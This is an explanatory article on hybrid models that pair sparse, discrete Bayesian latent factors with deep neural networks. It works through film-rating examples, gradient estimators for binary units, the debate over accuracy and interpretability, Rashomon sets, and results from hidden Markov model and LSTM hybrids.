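# Combining sparse, discrete latent factors with deep neural networks for accuracy and interpretability

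## What sparse discrete factors and deep representations are

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that a statistical model infers for each example and uses to explain or predict the data. In a long line of Bayesian models, these factors are discrete (each takes a value from a finite set, such as on or off) and sparse (only a few are on for any one example), so a person can read an example's factors roughly as they would read the tags on a film. A deep neural network instead passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies by adjustable weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Each layer outputs a vector of real numbers, called a deep representation of the input. These networks usually predict images and text better than the older models do, but the individual numbers in the vector rarely have a meaning that anyone can state.

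A hybrid model uses readable factors for part of the work and a deep network for the rest. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose by including the readable part. Building a hybrid takes a few tools from each tradition, which are easiest to understand through a small example.

### Two descriptions of a film

Take three imaginary films, four genre factors, and a made-up dense vector for each film.

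| Film | Horror | Comedy | Space | Romance | Dense vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster on a space station | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.83, −1.12, 0.40) |
| Two rivals fall in love | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−0.95, 0.27, 0.66) |
| Incompetent astronauts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.12, −0.58, 0.91) |

A reader can see immediately from the binary columns that the first and third films share only a setting. The dense vectors may hold the same information, since films set in space could well lie close together, but no single coordinate represents "space".

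There is a mathematical reason for this, at least in linear models. If a model uses its dense factors only through weighted sums, someone can rotate all the vectors, rotate the weights back to match, and leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, makes the point that dense latent variables are fixed only up to such a rotation, and that sparsity rules out many of the equivalent versions, because most rotations turn zeros into non-zeros. (Whether the data fix the factors at all is the problem of identifiability.)

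### The binary factor model

Suppose three viewers rate the films, and we record each rating as stars above or below that viewer's average. To model these ratings with the genre columns, we give each factor a row of weights.

| Factor | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Comedy | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Space | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Romance | −1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |

Call this table A, a film's row of zeros and ones z, and its ratings x. The binary factor model is then

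x = zA + noise.

For the space-station film, z = (1, 0, 1, 0), so zA is the horror row plus the space row, (1.5, −0.5, −0.5). Ana should like the film, and the other two viewers should slightly dislike it. The noise, usually Gaussian, accounts for variation the factors don't explain. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) describes the general form of this model and a richer related model for film ratings, in which both viewers and films have binary vectors and a matrix of real-valued weights links the two.

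The older alternative, a mixture model, puts each example in exactly one class. A horror film set in space would need its own class, separate from the classes for horror films and space films. Binary factors can combine, so four of them can describe 16 kinds of film.

A program has to work out z from the ratings. In a Bayesian model, the prior is the probability of each setting of the factors before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given setting. The posterior is the probability of each setting after seeing the data, and Bayes' theorem gives it as the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all settings. Inference means computing the posterior or an approximation to it.

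Say a new film gets ratings of (1.4, −0.3, −0.6), the prior gives each factor a one-in-four chance of being on, and the noise has a standard deviation of half a star. Computing the posterior over all 16 settings gives about 81% to the setting with only horror and space on. The next most probable setting, at about 7%, has every factor off. It fits the ratings far worse, but its prior probability is nine times as high. Adding up the settings that include horror gives a 92% probability that the film is horror. The output is therefore a readable description of the film, with a probability for each factor.

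The sum is hard to compute because it grows from 16 terms with four factors to more than a billion with thirty. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) sorts the ways around this into two groups. Monte Carlo methods draw random samples from the posterior, while variational methods search a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The paper also reports a long-standing complaint from practitioners that Bayesian methods are often too slow even for small problems.

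Ghahramani and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a Monte Carlo method that updates one entry of z at a time. It computes the probability that the entry is 1, given the data and the current value of everything else, then randomly sets the entry to 1 or 0 according to that probability. After enough passes, the sampled values behave like draws from the posterior. They tested it on 100 artificial images of 6 × 6 pixels. Each image was a sum of up to four simple shapes, each present with probability one half, plus noise half as strong as the shapes. The sampler started with a single factor and no information about the shapes. It settled down after about 100 passes, and its four most common factors matched the four shapes. This is encouraging, but the data came from exactly the kind of model that the sampler assumes, which is not true of real photographs.

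### A prior that leaves the number of factors open

The Indian buffet process removes the need to fix the number of factors in advance. It is a prior over binary matrices (one row per example, one column per factor) with no upper limit on the number of columns.

Ghahramani and colleagues derive it as a limit. They start with K factors and give each factor k its own probability π_k of being on, drawn from Beta(α/K, 1), a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 in which the modeller chooses the constant α. For each example, factor k is then on with probability π_k. The mean of Beta(α/K, 1) is α/(K + α), so the expected number of active factors per example is Kα/(K + α), which approaches α as K grows. With α = 3, this is 2.3 for K = 10, 2.9 for K = 100, 2.99 for K = 1,000, and 3 in the limit. Each example stays sparse as K grows without bound because nearly all the new factors are nearly always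 off. At K = 1,000, about 986 factors have a probability below 1% of being on.

The name comes from an equivalent story about a restaurant, in which customers are examples and dishes are factors. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α (the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events). Customer i takes, with probability m/i, each dish that earlier customers have tried, where m is how many of them took it, and then tries a Poisson number of new dishes with mean α/i. Later customers are therefore more likely to take dishes that are already popular, and they try fewer new ones on average.

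With α = 3, the second customer takes on average half of the first customer's three dishes and adds 1.5 new ones, for a total of 3. Customer i likewise takes on average (i − 1)α/i old dishes and α/i new ones, for a total of α. The number of distinct dishes keeps rising, but slowly. Its mean is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 15.6, after 100 customers and only about 22.5 after 1,000. This number is again Poisson, so its standard deviation after 100 customers is about 4. For 100 films, the prior therefore implies around 16 genres, with an average of three per film, and the estimate can then move up or down with the data.

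One constant controls both the number of factors per example and the total number of factors, so the two can't be set separately. Ghahramani and colleagues add a second constant, β, that controls how much examples share factors. Increasing β from 1 to 5 keeps three factors per film but raises the expected total for 100 films to about 47.

An on-or-off switch is often too crude, since a film can be slightly or very frightening. A spike-and-slab prior keeps the exact zeros and lets the non-zero values vary. In Zhang's version, which he traces to Mitchell and Beauchamp in 1988, a factor equals exactly 0 with probability 1 − π (the spike) and otherwise takes a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (the slab). This is the same as multiplying an on-or-off switch by a strength. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011) write it that way for whole matrices in *The Indian Buffet Process*,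 with a binary matrix Z marking which factors each example has and a second matrix V holding their values. An Indian buffet process on Z then gives a spike-and-slab model with no fixed number of factors.

### The variational autoencoder

Gibbs sampling has to revisit every switch for every example, and a sum of weighted rows is too simple a model for the pixels of a photograph. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) addresses both problems with the variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. The decoder takes latent factors z and outputs a probability distribution over data, p(x|z), replacing A with a nonlinear function. The encoder takes an example x and outputs q(z|x), a distribution over its factors that approximates the posterior. After training, inferring the factors of a new example takes only one pass through the encoder.

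Both networks train on one objective, the evidence lower bound:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction, meaning how probable the example is, on average, when the decoder works from factors that the encoder sampled. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output for this example is from the prior p(z). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. For a binary factor with a prior probability of 0.25, an encoder output of 0.9 adds about 0.95 to the penalty, so the factor has to improve the reconstruction term by more than that to be worth switching on.

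The ELBO is called a lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the example under the model. This follows because log p(x) equals the ELBO plus the divergence between q(z|x) and the true posterior, and that divergence cannot be negative. Adjusting the encoder's weights to raise the ELBO therefore moves q(z|x) towards the true posterior.

Training needs the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the objective. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards from the output, layer by layer. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw, because a sample has no derivative with respect to the parameters of the distribution it came from. Kingma and Welling solve this with the reparameterization trick. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the program draws a number ε from a standard normal distribution,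 and the factor is z = μ + σε. All the randomness is then in ε, and z changes smoothly with μ and σ. In their experiments, one draw per example was enough as long as each training step averaged over about 100 examples.

All of this assumed continuous factors, so a plain variational autoencoder produces the kind of dense vector shown in the last column of the film table. That vector again has the rotation problem.

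### Gradients through a switch

Suppose the encoder gives the factor "horror" a probability of 0.70. To sample the factor, the program draws a uniform random number, say 0.40, and turns the factor on because 0.40 is below 0.70. With the same draw, raising the probability to 0.71 leaves the factor on, so the output doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, state more generally that the derivative of a binary unit is 0 almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no useful gradient gets through. Rolfe (2016), in *Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, reaches the same conclusion by noting that the reparameterization trick needs a differentiable map from noise to sample, and for a discrete variable that map is a step function.

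The average loss is smooth in the probability, though. Suppose a sigmoid function turns a number a into the probability p, h is the sampled 0 or 1, and L is the loss. Bengio and colleagues prove that (h − p) × L is an unbiased estimate of the average loss's gradient with respect to a. If p = 0.7 and the loss is 1 with the factor on and 3 with it off, the true gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − 3) = −0.42, so raising a helps. The estimate is +0.3 in 70% of draws and −2.1 in the other 30%. These average to −0.42, but most draws have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces this variance without adding bias, but according to Rolfe's account of the literature, baselines help only somewhat.

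The straight-through estimator is biased. In the forward pass, the unit outputs a hard 0 or 1. The backward pass treats the threshold as the identity function, so it uses the gradient with respect to h as the gradient with respect to a. In the example, if the loss is linear between its two values, the estimator returns −2 on every draw, which has the right direction but the wrong size. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They warn that the direction is only reliable for a single layer of such units and that several layers in a row can reverse it.

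A classifier of handwritten digits used 2,000 binary gates, each on about 10% of the time, to control which hidden units were active. Its test error was 1.39% with straight-through gates and 1.89% with the unbiased estimator, while the best ordinary network in the comparison reached 1.60%. This shows that a biased but less noisy gradient estimate can train a network better than an unbiased one. The experiment is small, however, and the gap between 1.39% and 1.60% is 21 digits if the test set has the usual 10,000.

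*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes two estimators that are both called straight-through. One is the plain copy. The other starts from the exact gradient p(1 − p)(L(1) − L(0)) and replaces the difference in losses with the local slope, which would give exactly −0.42 in the example. Bengio and colleagues tried multiplying by the p(1 − p) factor and got better results without it. But the plain copy did worse than another estimator in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), a later study of networks whose units are noisy physical devices. Test accuracy stayed below roughly 93% with the plain copy in the hidden layer, but passed 98% with that other estimator there and straight-through kept for the output.

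The other common remedy is to soften the switch during training. It applies to a choice among several options, and on-or-off is the case with two. It rests on a way of sampling that *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) lays out in two steps: for each option j with probability π_j, draw a uniform number u_j and compute g_j = −log(−log u_j), which is a sample of so-called Gumbel noise; then pick the option with the largest log π_j + g_j. This selects each option with exactly the right probability. Picking the largest is still a hard step with no gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced it with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1:

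s = softmax((log π + g) / τ).

The constant τ is the temperature. Take three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and noise values of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.5. The hard rule picks the second option. At τ = 1 the softmax gives shares of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04, which only slightly favour the second option. At τ = 0.1 it gives 0.11, 0.89 and 0.00. As τ approaches zero the shares approach a true one-or-nothing sample, so the usual practice is to start with a high τ and lower it during training. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the hope that the softened objective's non-zero gradients approximate the true ones. Softening can also reduce readability, because while τ is well above zero the "switch" carries a real number, and a decoder can learn to use the decimals.

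Rolfe's solution keeps each latent variable strictly binary and pairs it with a continuous variable that is exactly zero when the binary variable is 0 and spread between 0 and 1 when it is 1. The decoder receives only the continuous variable, and the map from noise to that variable is smooth enough to differentiate. This is close to a spike-and-slab prior, used for a computational purpose.

### What "interpretable" has meant

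A sampler or an encoder returns columns of zeros and ones, and a person adds a label such as "horror" after looking at the films in a column. Whether the result is interpretable depends on what the word means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used it in several different senses, often without specifying which.

He separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a model after training. Examples of post-hoc explanation are a verbal justification, a heat map over an image or a list of similar cases. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate quantity has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance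 a proof that it converges to a unique solution.

The four-factor film model is simulatable, since anyone can add two rows of a table. With 5,000 factors it would not be, even if every factor had a perfect name. Lipton makes this argument against calling linear models inherently interpretable, and adds that a large enough linear model or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Sparse discrete factors are mostly meant to provide decomposability, but here his distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation blurs. The factor model's arithmetic can be inspected, but the meaning of each factor usually comes from someone reading its strongest examples. Lipton classes the equivalent practice in models of text, showing the top words of each topic, as a post-hoc technique. Post-hoc explanations can be plausible but wrong, so a model with a transparent mechanism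 can still depend on labels that nobody has checked.

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, sorts ways of evaluating interpretability by how close they come to real use. The most demanding kind tests explanations with their intended users doing their actual job, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the model's factors. A less demanding kind gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its factors or choosing the better of two explanations. The least demanding kind involves no people and computes a proxy, such as the number of active factors or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model in question. Sparsity is itself a proxy. A limit of three active factors per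 film is easy to check and optimise for, but a model can meet it with factors that no viewer would recognise.

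## Whether readable factors must cost accuracy

Limiting the number of active factors need not make a trained model less accurate. If every readable model also belongs to a larger class, the best model in that class is at least as accurate as the best readable one. But nobody knows which model is best, so training has to select one using a limited number of examples, and it often does this more reliably from a small class than from a large one.

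### Approximation and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, split a trained classifier's error rate on new examples into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class that training chooses from. The estimation error is how much higher the chosen classifier's error rate is. Restricting the class to readable classifiers can't reduce the approximation error but may reduce the estimation error.

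In an invented example, we use the four genre factors to predict whether a fourth viewer, Dan, will like a film. All 16 combinations of genres are equally common. Dan likes 80% of horror films and 20% of other films, except that he likes only 20% of the films that combine horror with romance and nothing else. The larger class contains all 2^16 = 65,536 tables that assign "like" or "dislike" to each combination. The readable class contains the four tables that depend only on whether the film is horror.

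The best table has an error rate of 20%, because Dan's ratings are noisy. The best readable rule, "Dan likes horror", is wrong 80% of the time on the exception, so its error rate is (15 × 20% + 80%)/16, or about 23.8%. Suppose training picks whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the training films and breaks ties at random. The expected error rates are below, with approximation error first and estimation error second.

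| Training films | Horror rule only | Any table |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (one per combination) | 23.8 + 2.7 = 26.5% | 20 + 12.0 = 32.0% |
| 80 (five per combination) | 23.8 + 0.0 = 23.8% | 20 + 3.5 = 23.5% |
| 240 (fifteen per combination) | 23.8 + 0.0 = 23.8% | 20 + 0.3 = 20.3% |

With 16 films, the readable class is 5.5 points more accurate than the full table, because the table copies a single noisy rating for each combination. With 240 films, the readable class is 3.5 points less accurate, which is nearly the whole difference in approximation error.

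Dziugaite and colleagues generalize this using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the horror rules and 16 for the full tables. Up to constants, standard theory bounds the estimation error by √(VC dimension / number of training examples). When the training examples far outnumber the larger class's VC dimension, estimation error is already small, so readability lowers accuracy by whatever approximation error it adds, which may be none. With a moderate amount of data, readability can lower accuracy, make no difference or improve it. A network's parameter count doesn't determine which case applies, because a class with an enormous VC dimension can have a small effective capacity on the data it is used on.

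An exception that matters for deep networks occurs when the larger class can get close to zero error. Its estimation error may then shrink in proportion to capacity/examples, without the square root. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the estimation error bound is 0.01 for a large class with capacity 100, but 0.05 for a readable class with capacity 25 that can't get close to zero error. The readable class can therefore have both higher approximation error and higher estimation error.

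This analysis works with any definition of interpretability that lets someone sort classifiers into readable and unreadable without looking at the training data. That condition is hard to meet with latent factors, which people usually label by looking at training examples. The analysis also doesn't give the size of the approximation gap. In the models of later sections, a gap can arise because the list of named concepts leaves out something the task needs, or because a discrete code can carry only a limited amount of information.

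### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin argues that researchers usually assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without testing for it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she criticises a widely circulated chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units and no data behind it. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

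Rudin's positive evidence comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a person's age. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them. Because these gains come from changing the data rather than the class of model, an experiment on a fixed benchmark would not measure them.

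Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones on structured data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, but by a limited margin.

In the later survey *Interpretable machine learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022) maintain that no evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they concede that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. This matters here because sparsity is one of the two properties that are supposed to make latent factors readable. They also distinguish tables from raw data such as pixels, sound and text, where neural networks have an advantage. For images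 they recommend interpretable neural networks, which they say lose no accuracy, and they don't usually include sparsity in the definition of interpretability. A classifier that used only a few pixels would be hard to interpret. So Rudin's argument is a good reason not to assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, but her evidence from tables can't rule that out for images or text.

### The Rashomon set

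*Disciplining Deliberation*, a 2024 paper on trade-offs in machine learning, describes the disagreement in terms of sets: the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Researchers call the set of accurate models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in a class whose training loss is within a chosen distance θ of the lowest:

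loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that falls inside this set.

We can count the set for Dan using true error rates instead of training loss. Each wrong entry in a table adds (80% − 20%)/16 = 3.75 points of error. With θ = 5 points, the set contains the best table and the 16 tables with one wrong entry. "Dan likes horror" is one of these 17, so by this standard readability does not reduce accuracy. With θ = 3 points, only the best table qualifies, so readability does reduce accuracy. Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends partly on how much error someone is willing to ignore.

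Noise makes the set larger. If Dan went against his usual taste 35% of the time instead of 20%, each wrong entry would add only 1.9 points, and 137 tables would qualify at θ = 5. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a 2023 paper, similarly argues that practitioners with noisy data should expect simpler models to do well. Its experiments used 19 data sets with decision trees and linear models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 overview, notes that the link between noise and a large Rashomon set has been proved only in specific cases.

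Semenova and colleagues prove that a large Rashomon set contains simple models under two main conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and every model in the set must have a simple model within some distance δ. We can then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the set. Each ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within δ. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

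The result depends heavily on the second condition. If a simple model lies close to the best model and the loss is smooth, the simple model is already nearly as good, however large the set is. The size of the set mainly affects how many such models there are. Another of their theorems assumes only that one simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one on the true distribution. They acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption from a sample.

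Their experiments used 38 tabular data sets to test whether the theory is plausible. They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, which here meant around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, the five algorithms performed within about 5 percentage points of each other, and the simpler ones generalised well. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike when the estimated ratio was small. The practical advice is to run several standard algorithms first and to search for a readable model if they all do about equally well.

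A margin of 5 points is generous, though, since the digit classifiers with 1.39% and 1.89% error in the last section would count as equally good. Semenova and colleagues also warn that trees of depth seven may represent other models poorly on data such as images.

### Finding the simple model

A program may be unable to find a simple, accurate model even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas made of three AND-clauses joined by OR, such as "(horror and not comedy) or (space and romance) or (comedy and not space)". A person can read such a formula easily, but unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm that has to output a formula of this form can reliably learn them in polynomial time.

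The task becomes feasible if the output can take another form. Any such formula is equivalent to a long list of conditions joined by AND, where each condition is an OR of three terms. If some formula fits the data perfectly, a program can start with all (2n)³ possible conditions on n variables (8 million for 100 variables) and delete each one that a positive example violates. Learning in this larger class is fast, but it needs more training data and gives an answer that few people could read. Requiring a readable formula here adds no approximation error and only makes the search harder.

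Decision trees have a milder version of the problem. Finding the best sparse tree is NP-complete, so most software builds trees greedily from the top. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, the greedy algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves on a standard test problem, while a 2020 algorithm that searches for the optimal tree found a better one with 9. At the time of their survey, the best optimal methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of binary variables in about ten minutes. When a readable model performs poorly, the cause may therefore be a poor search rather than a limit of the model class, but the exact methods that could determine which don't scale to language models.

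### Rashomon sets of deep networks

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduces what it describes as the first method for computing Rashomon sets in computer vision. The method applies to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes. According to the paper, all earlier algorithms were for yes-or-no classification of tabular data.

Nobody can enumerate the set for ordinary networks, so researchers sample from it. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) does this by randomly switching off units during prediction. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists other methods, including retraining with different random seeds and perturbing the last layer.

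The answer depends partly on the choice of method. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026) trained pools of models that differed in one source of randomness at a time and counted how many came close to the best. Varying the initial weights often gave the widest spread of accuracies, so fewer models qualified than when the order of the data varied. On two easy image data sets, every model qualified even when the allowed gap from the best was small, while on harder data the number grew more gradually as the gap widened.

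None of this shows that a readable model exists among the accurate deep networks. A hundred networks trained with different seeds may all be equally unreadable. Prototype networks are designed to be readable, as are concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the label. Comparing such models with each other can't measure how much accuracy is lost relative to an unrestricted network. The theorem requires a simple model near every accurate one, which is still an assumption for deep networks on images or text.

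### An invertible map to readable factors

Another approach leaves the accurate model alone and translates its representation. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, take the vector z that a trained network computes and map it to a new vector z\* with a function that has an exact inverse. The function is a chain of steps of the form

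f(z) = z + u h(wᵀz + b),

where h is a fixed nonlinear function and training sets the vectors u and w and the number b. Each step moves z along the direction u by an amount that depends on z.

Suppose that in a model of handwritten digits, stroke thickness depends on z₁ + z₂², so neither coordinate represents it alone. The map z\* = (z₁ + z₂², z₂) puts thickness in the first coordinate. It sends (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2), and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first recovers (0.5, 2) exactly. A program can therefore make a prediction from z\* by inverting the map and running the rest of the original network on z. The prediction is the same as before, so accuracy can't change.

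Invertibility alone doesn't make z\* readable, since shuffling the coordinates is also invertible. The method also needs side information, in which people supply attributes such as digit identity or thickness for a small subset of the examples. Training favours maps that let a simple linear model predict these attributes from z\*. Adel and colleagues also provide a rule for choosing which example a person should label next. There is no particular reason for attributes that nobody supplies to line up with a coordinate, and an invertible map can't recover an attribute that the original network has discarded.

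They compared this invertible map with a joint method that learns the representation and its readability together, which puts reconstruction accuracy at risk. They scored readability by finding the coordinate most informative about each attribute and measuring how well a linear model predicts the attribute from it. The invertible map scored 95.2% on handwritten digits, against 89.8% for the joint method. The joint method did better on photographs of house numbers, 90.1% to 85.7%, and on images of chairs, 89.8% to 87.4%. Keeping the original representation can therefore limit how readable the result is. The methods optimise something very close to this score, so it isn't independent evidence that people understand the coordinates.

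The guarantee of unchanged accuracy covers a narrower kind of interpretability than a sparse factor model offers. A person can read the thickness coordinate, but the calculation from z\* to the output still uses the inverse map and the original network, which are as opaque as before. The guarantee also doesn't cover factors that are only on or off. Ten such factors have 1,024 possible combinations, so if a network produces more than 1,024 different vectors, some must share a combination and no inverse exists. This lowers accuracy if the task needs the distinctions that the factors erase.

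## Pairing a Bayesian model with a neural network

If a few discrete factors erase distinctions that a task needs, a neural network can carry those distinctions to the output through a residual pathway, a separate, unlabelled channel. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) combines a readable hidden Markov model with a small recurrent network to predict text one character at a time. Some image classifiers have a similar pathway beside named concepts.

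### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model assumes that a hidden state generates each character and that the next state depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption). The state takes one of K values, so exactly one factor is on at each position. A transition table T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and an emission table E gives the probability of each character in each state.

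Take a made-up language with two states and three characters.

| Current state | Emits "a" | Emits "b" | Emits a space | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose the two states are equally probable until the program reads an "a". Bayes' theorem then gives state 1 a probability of 89%. After one move, state 1 has a probability of only 24%, and the emission table predicts "a" with 27%, "b" with 55% and a space with 18%. In general, if p_t(s) is the probability of state s given the text so far, the prediction is

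P(next character = x) = Σ_s Σ_s′ p_t(s) T(s, s′) E(s′, x).

The vector p_t, sometimes called the belief state, contains all the information the model stores about the text. A model with 10 states can keep track of an open bracket only if some of those states represent open brackets.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fit the tables with a method related to Gibbs sampling. It computes p_t from left to right, draws a complete sequence of states from right to left, and then draws new tables based on how often each transition and emission occurred in that sequence.

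### The recurrent network

A recurrent network also reads one character at a time and carries a summary forward, but its summary is a dense vector. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network designed to use information from far back in the sequence. It computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of its memory to keep, how much new information to write and how much to output. When the gate that controls how much memory to keep stays near 1, the network can preserve a value for many steps.

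The LSTMs have one layer and output vectors of 5 to 20 numbers, which is tiny even for 2016. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez hoped that adding a Markov model would let them use an LSTM small enough for people to interpret each dimension. They cite earlier work in which people could interpret about 10% of an LSTM's memory dimensions by eye, including some that tracked quotation marks and brackets.

### Three ways to combine them

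The first design leaves a trained LSTM unchanged and fits a 20-state Markov model to its vectors, with each state emitting vectors from a Gaussian distribution. This post-hoc explanation predicted text worse than a Markov model fitted directly to the characters. *Building Interpretable Models*, Krakovna's doctoral thesis (2016), reports that the first design's Markov model got worse at prediction during training and suggests that it was overfitting to the LSTM's vectors. The largest variations in the vectors may also not be the ones that matter most for predicting the next character.

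The sequential hybrid fits the Markov model to the text first and then freezes it. If h_t is the LSTM's vector, the hybrid predicts

P(next character) = softmax(W h_t + U p_t).

Each column of U belongs to one Markov state and holds a score for every character, so a person could read it as a list of the characters the state favours. Training adjusts W, U and the LSTM, and the LSTM only has to correct the Markov model's mistakes. But the prediction depends on the sum of both terms, so U alone doesn't explain it.

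The third design has the same output layer but trains both parts together by gradient descent, which took about ten times as long as the sequential method. *Hidden Markov models as recurrent neural networks*, a 2020 paper on Alzheimer's disease, later proved that a recurrent network can optimise the same likelihood as a hidden Markov model while keeping parameters that people can interpret as transitions and emissions.

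### Accuracy on text

The three data sets were Shakespeare (1 million characters), source code from the Linux kernel (5 million) and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text (5 million). The scores below, from Krakovna, are average log probabilities of the correct next character on validation text, so scores closer to zero are better. A rise from −2.41 to −2.30 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct character rises from 9% to 10%.

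| Text and LSTM size | LSTM alone | Sequential, 10 states | Sequential, 20 states | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.21 |
| Shakespeare, 10 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.16 | −2.12 |
| Shakespeare, 15 | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −2.03 |
| Shakespeare, 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
| Linux, 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.25 | −2.35 |
| Linux, 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.07 | −2.18 |
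| Linux, 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Linux, 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.85 | −1.90 |
| Penn Treebank, 5 | −2.22 | −2.14 | −2.06 | −2.08 |
| Penn Treebank, 10 | −1.99 | −1.94 | −1.93 | −1.94 |
| Penn Treebank, 15 | −1.82 | −1.81 | −1.80 | – |
| Penn Treebank, 20 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

Markov models alone did much worse. With 20 states, they scored −2.50 on Shakespeare, −2.55 on Linux and −2.28 on the Penn Treebank. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez published a second workshop version later in 2016, in which some of the joint Linux scores are 0.01 or 0.02 lower.

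The gain from adding a Markov model shrinks as the LSTM grows. With 10 states, the gain falls from 0.08 to zero on the Penn Treebank and from 0.21 to 0.01 on Linux. On Shakespeare, the 10-state sequential hybrid is worse than the plain LSTM at sizes 15 and 20, contrary to the papers' general statement that the hybrid does slightly better at equal LSTM size. The 20-state hybrid stays ahead throughout, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the largest size.

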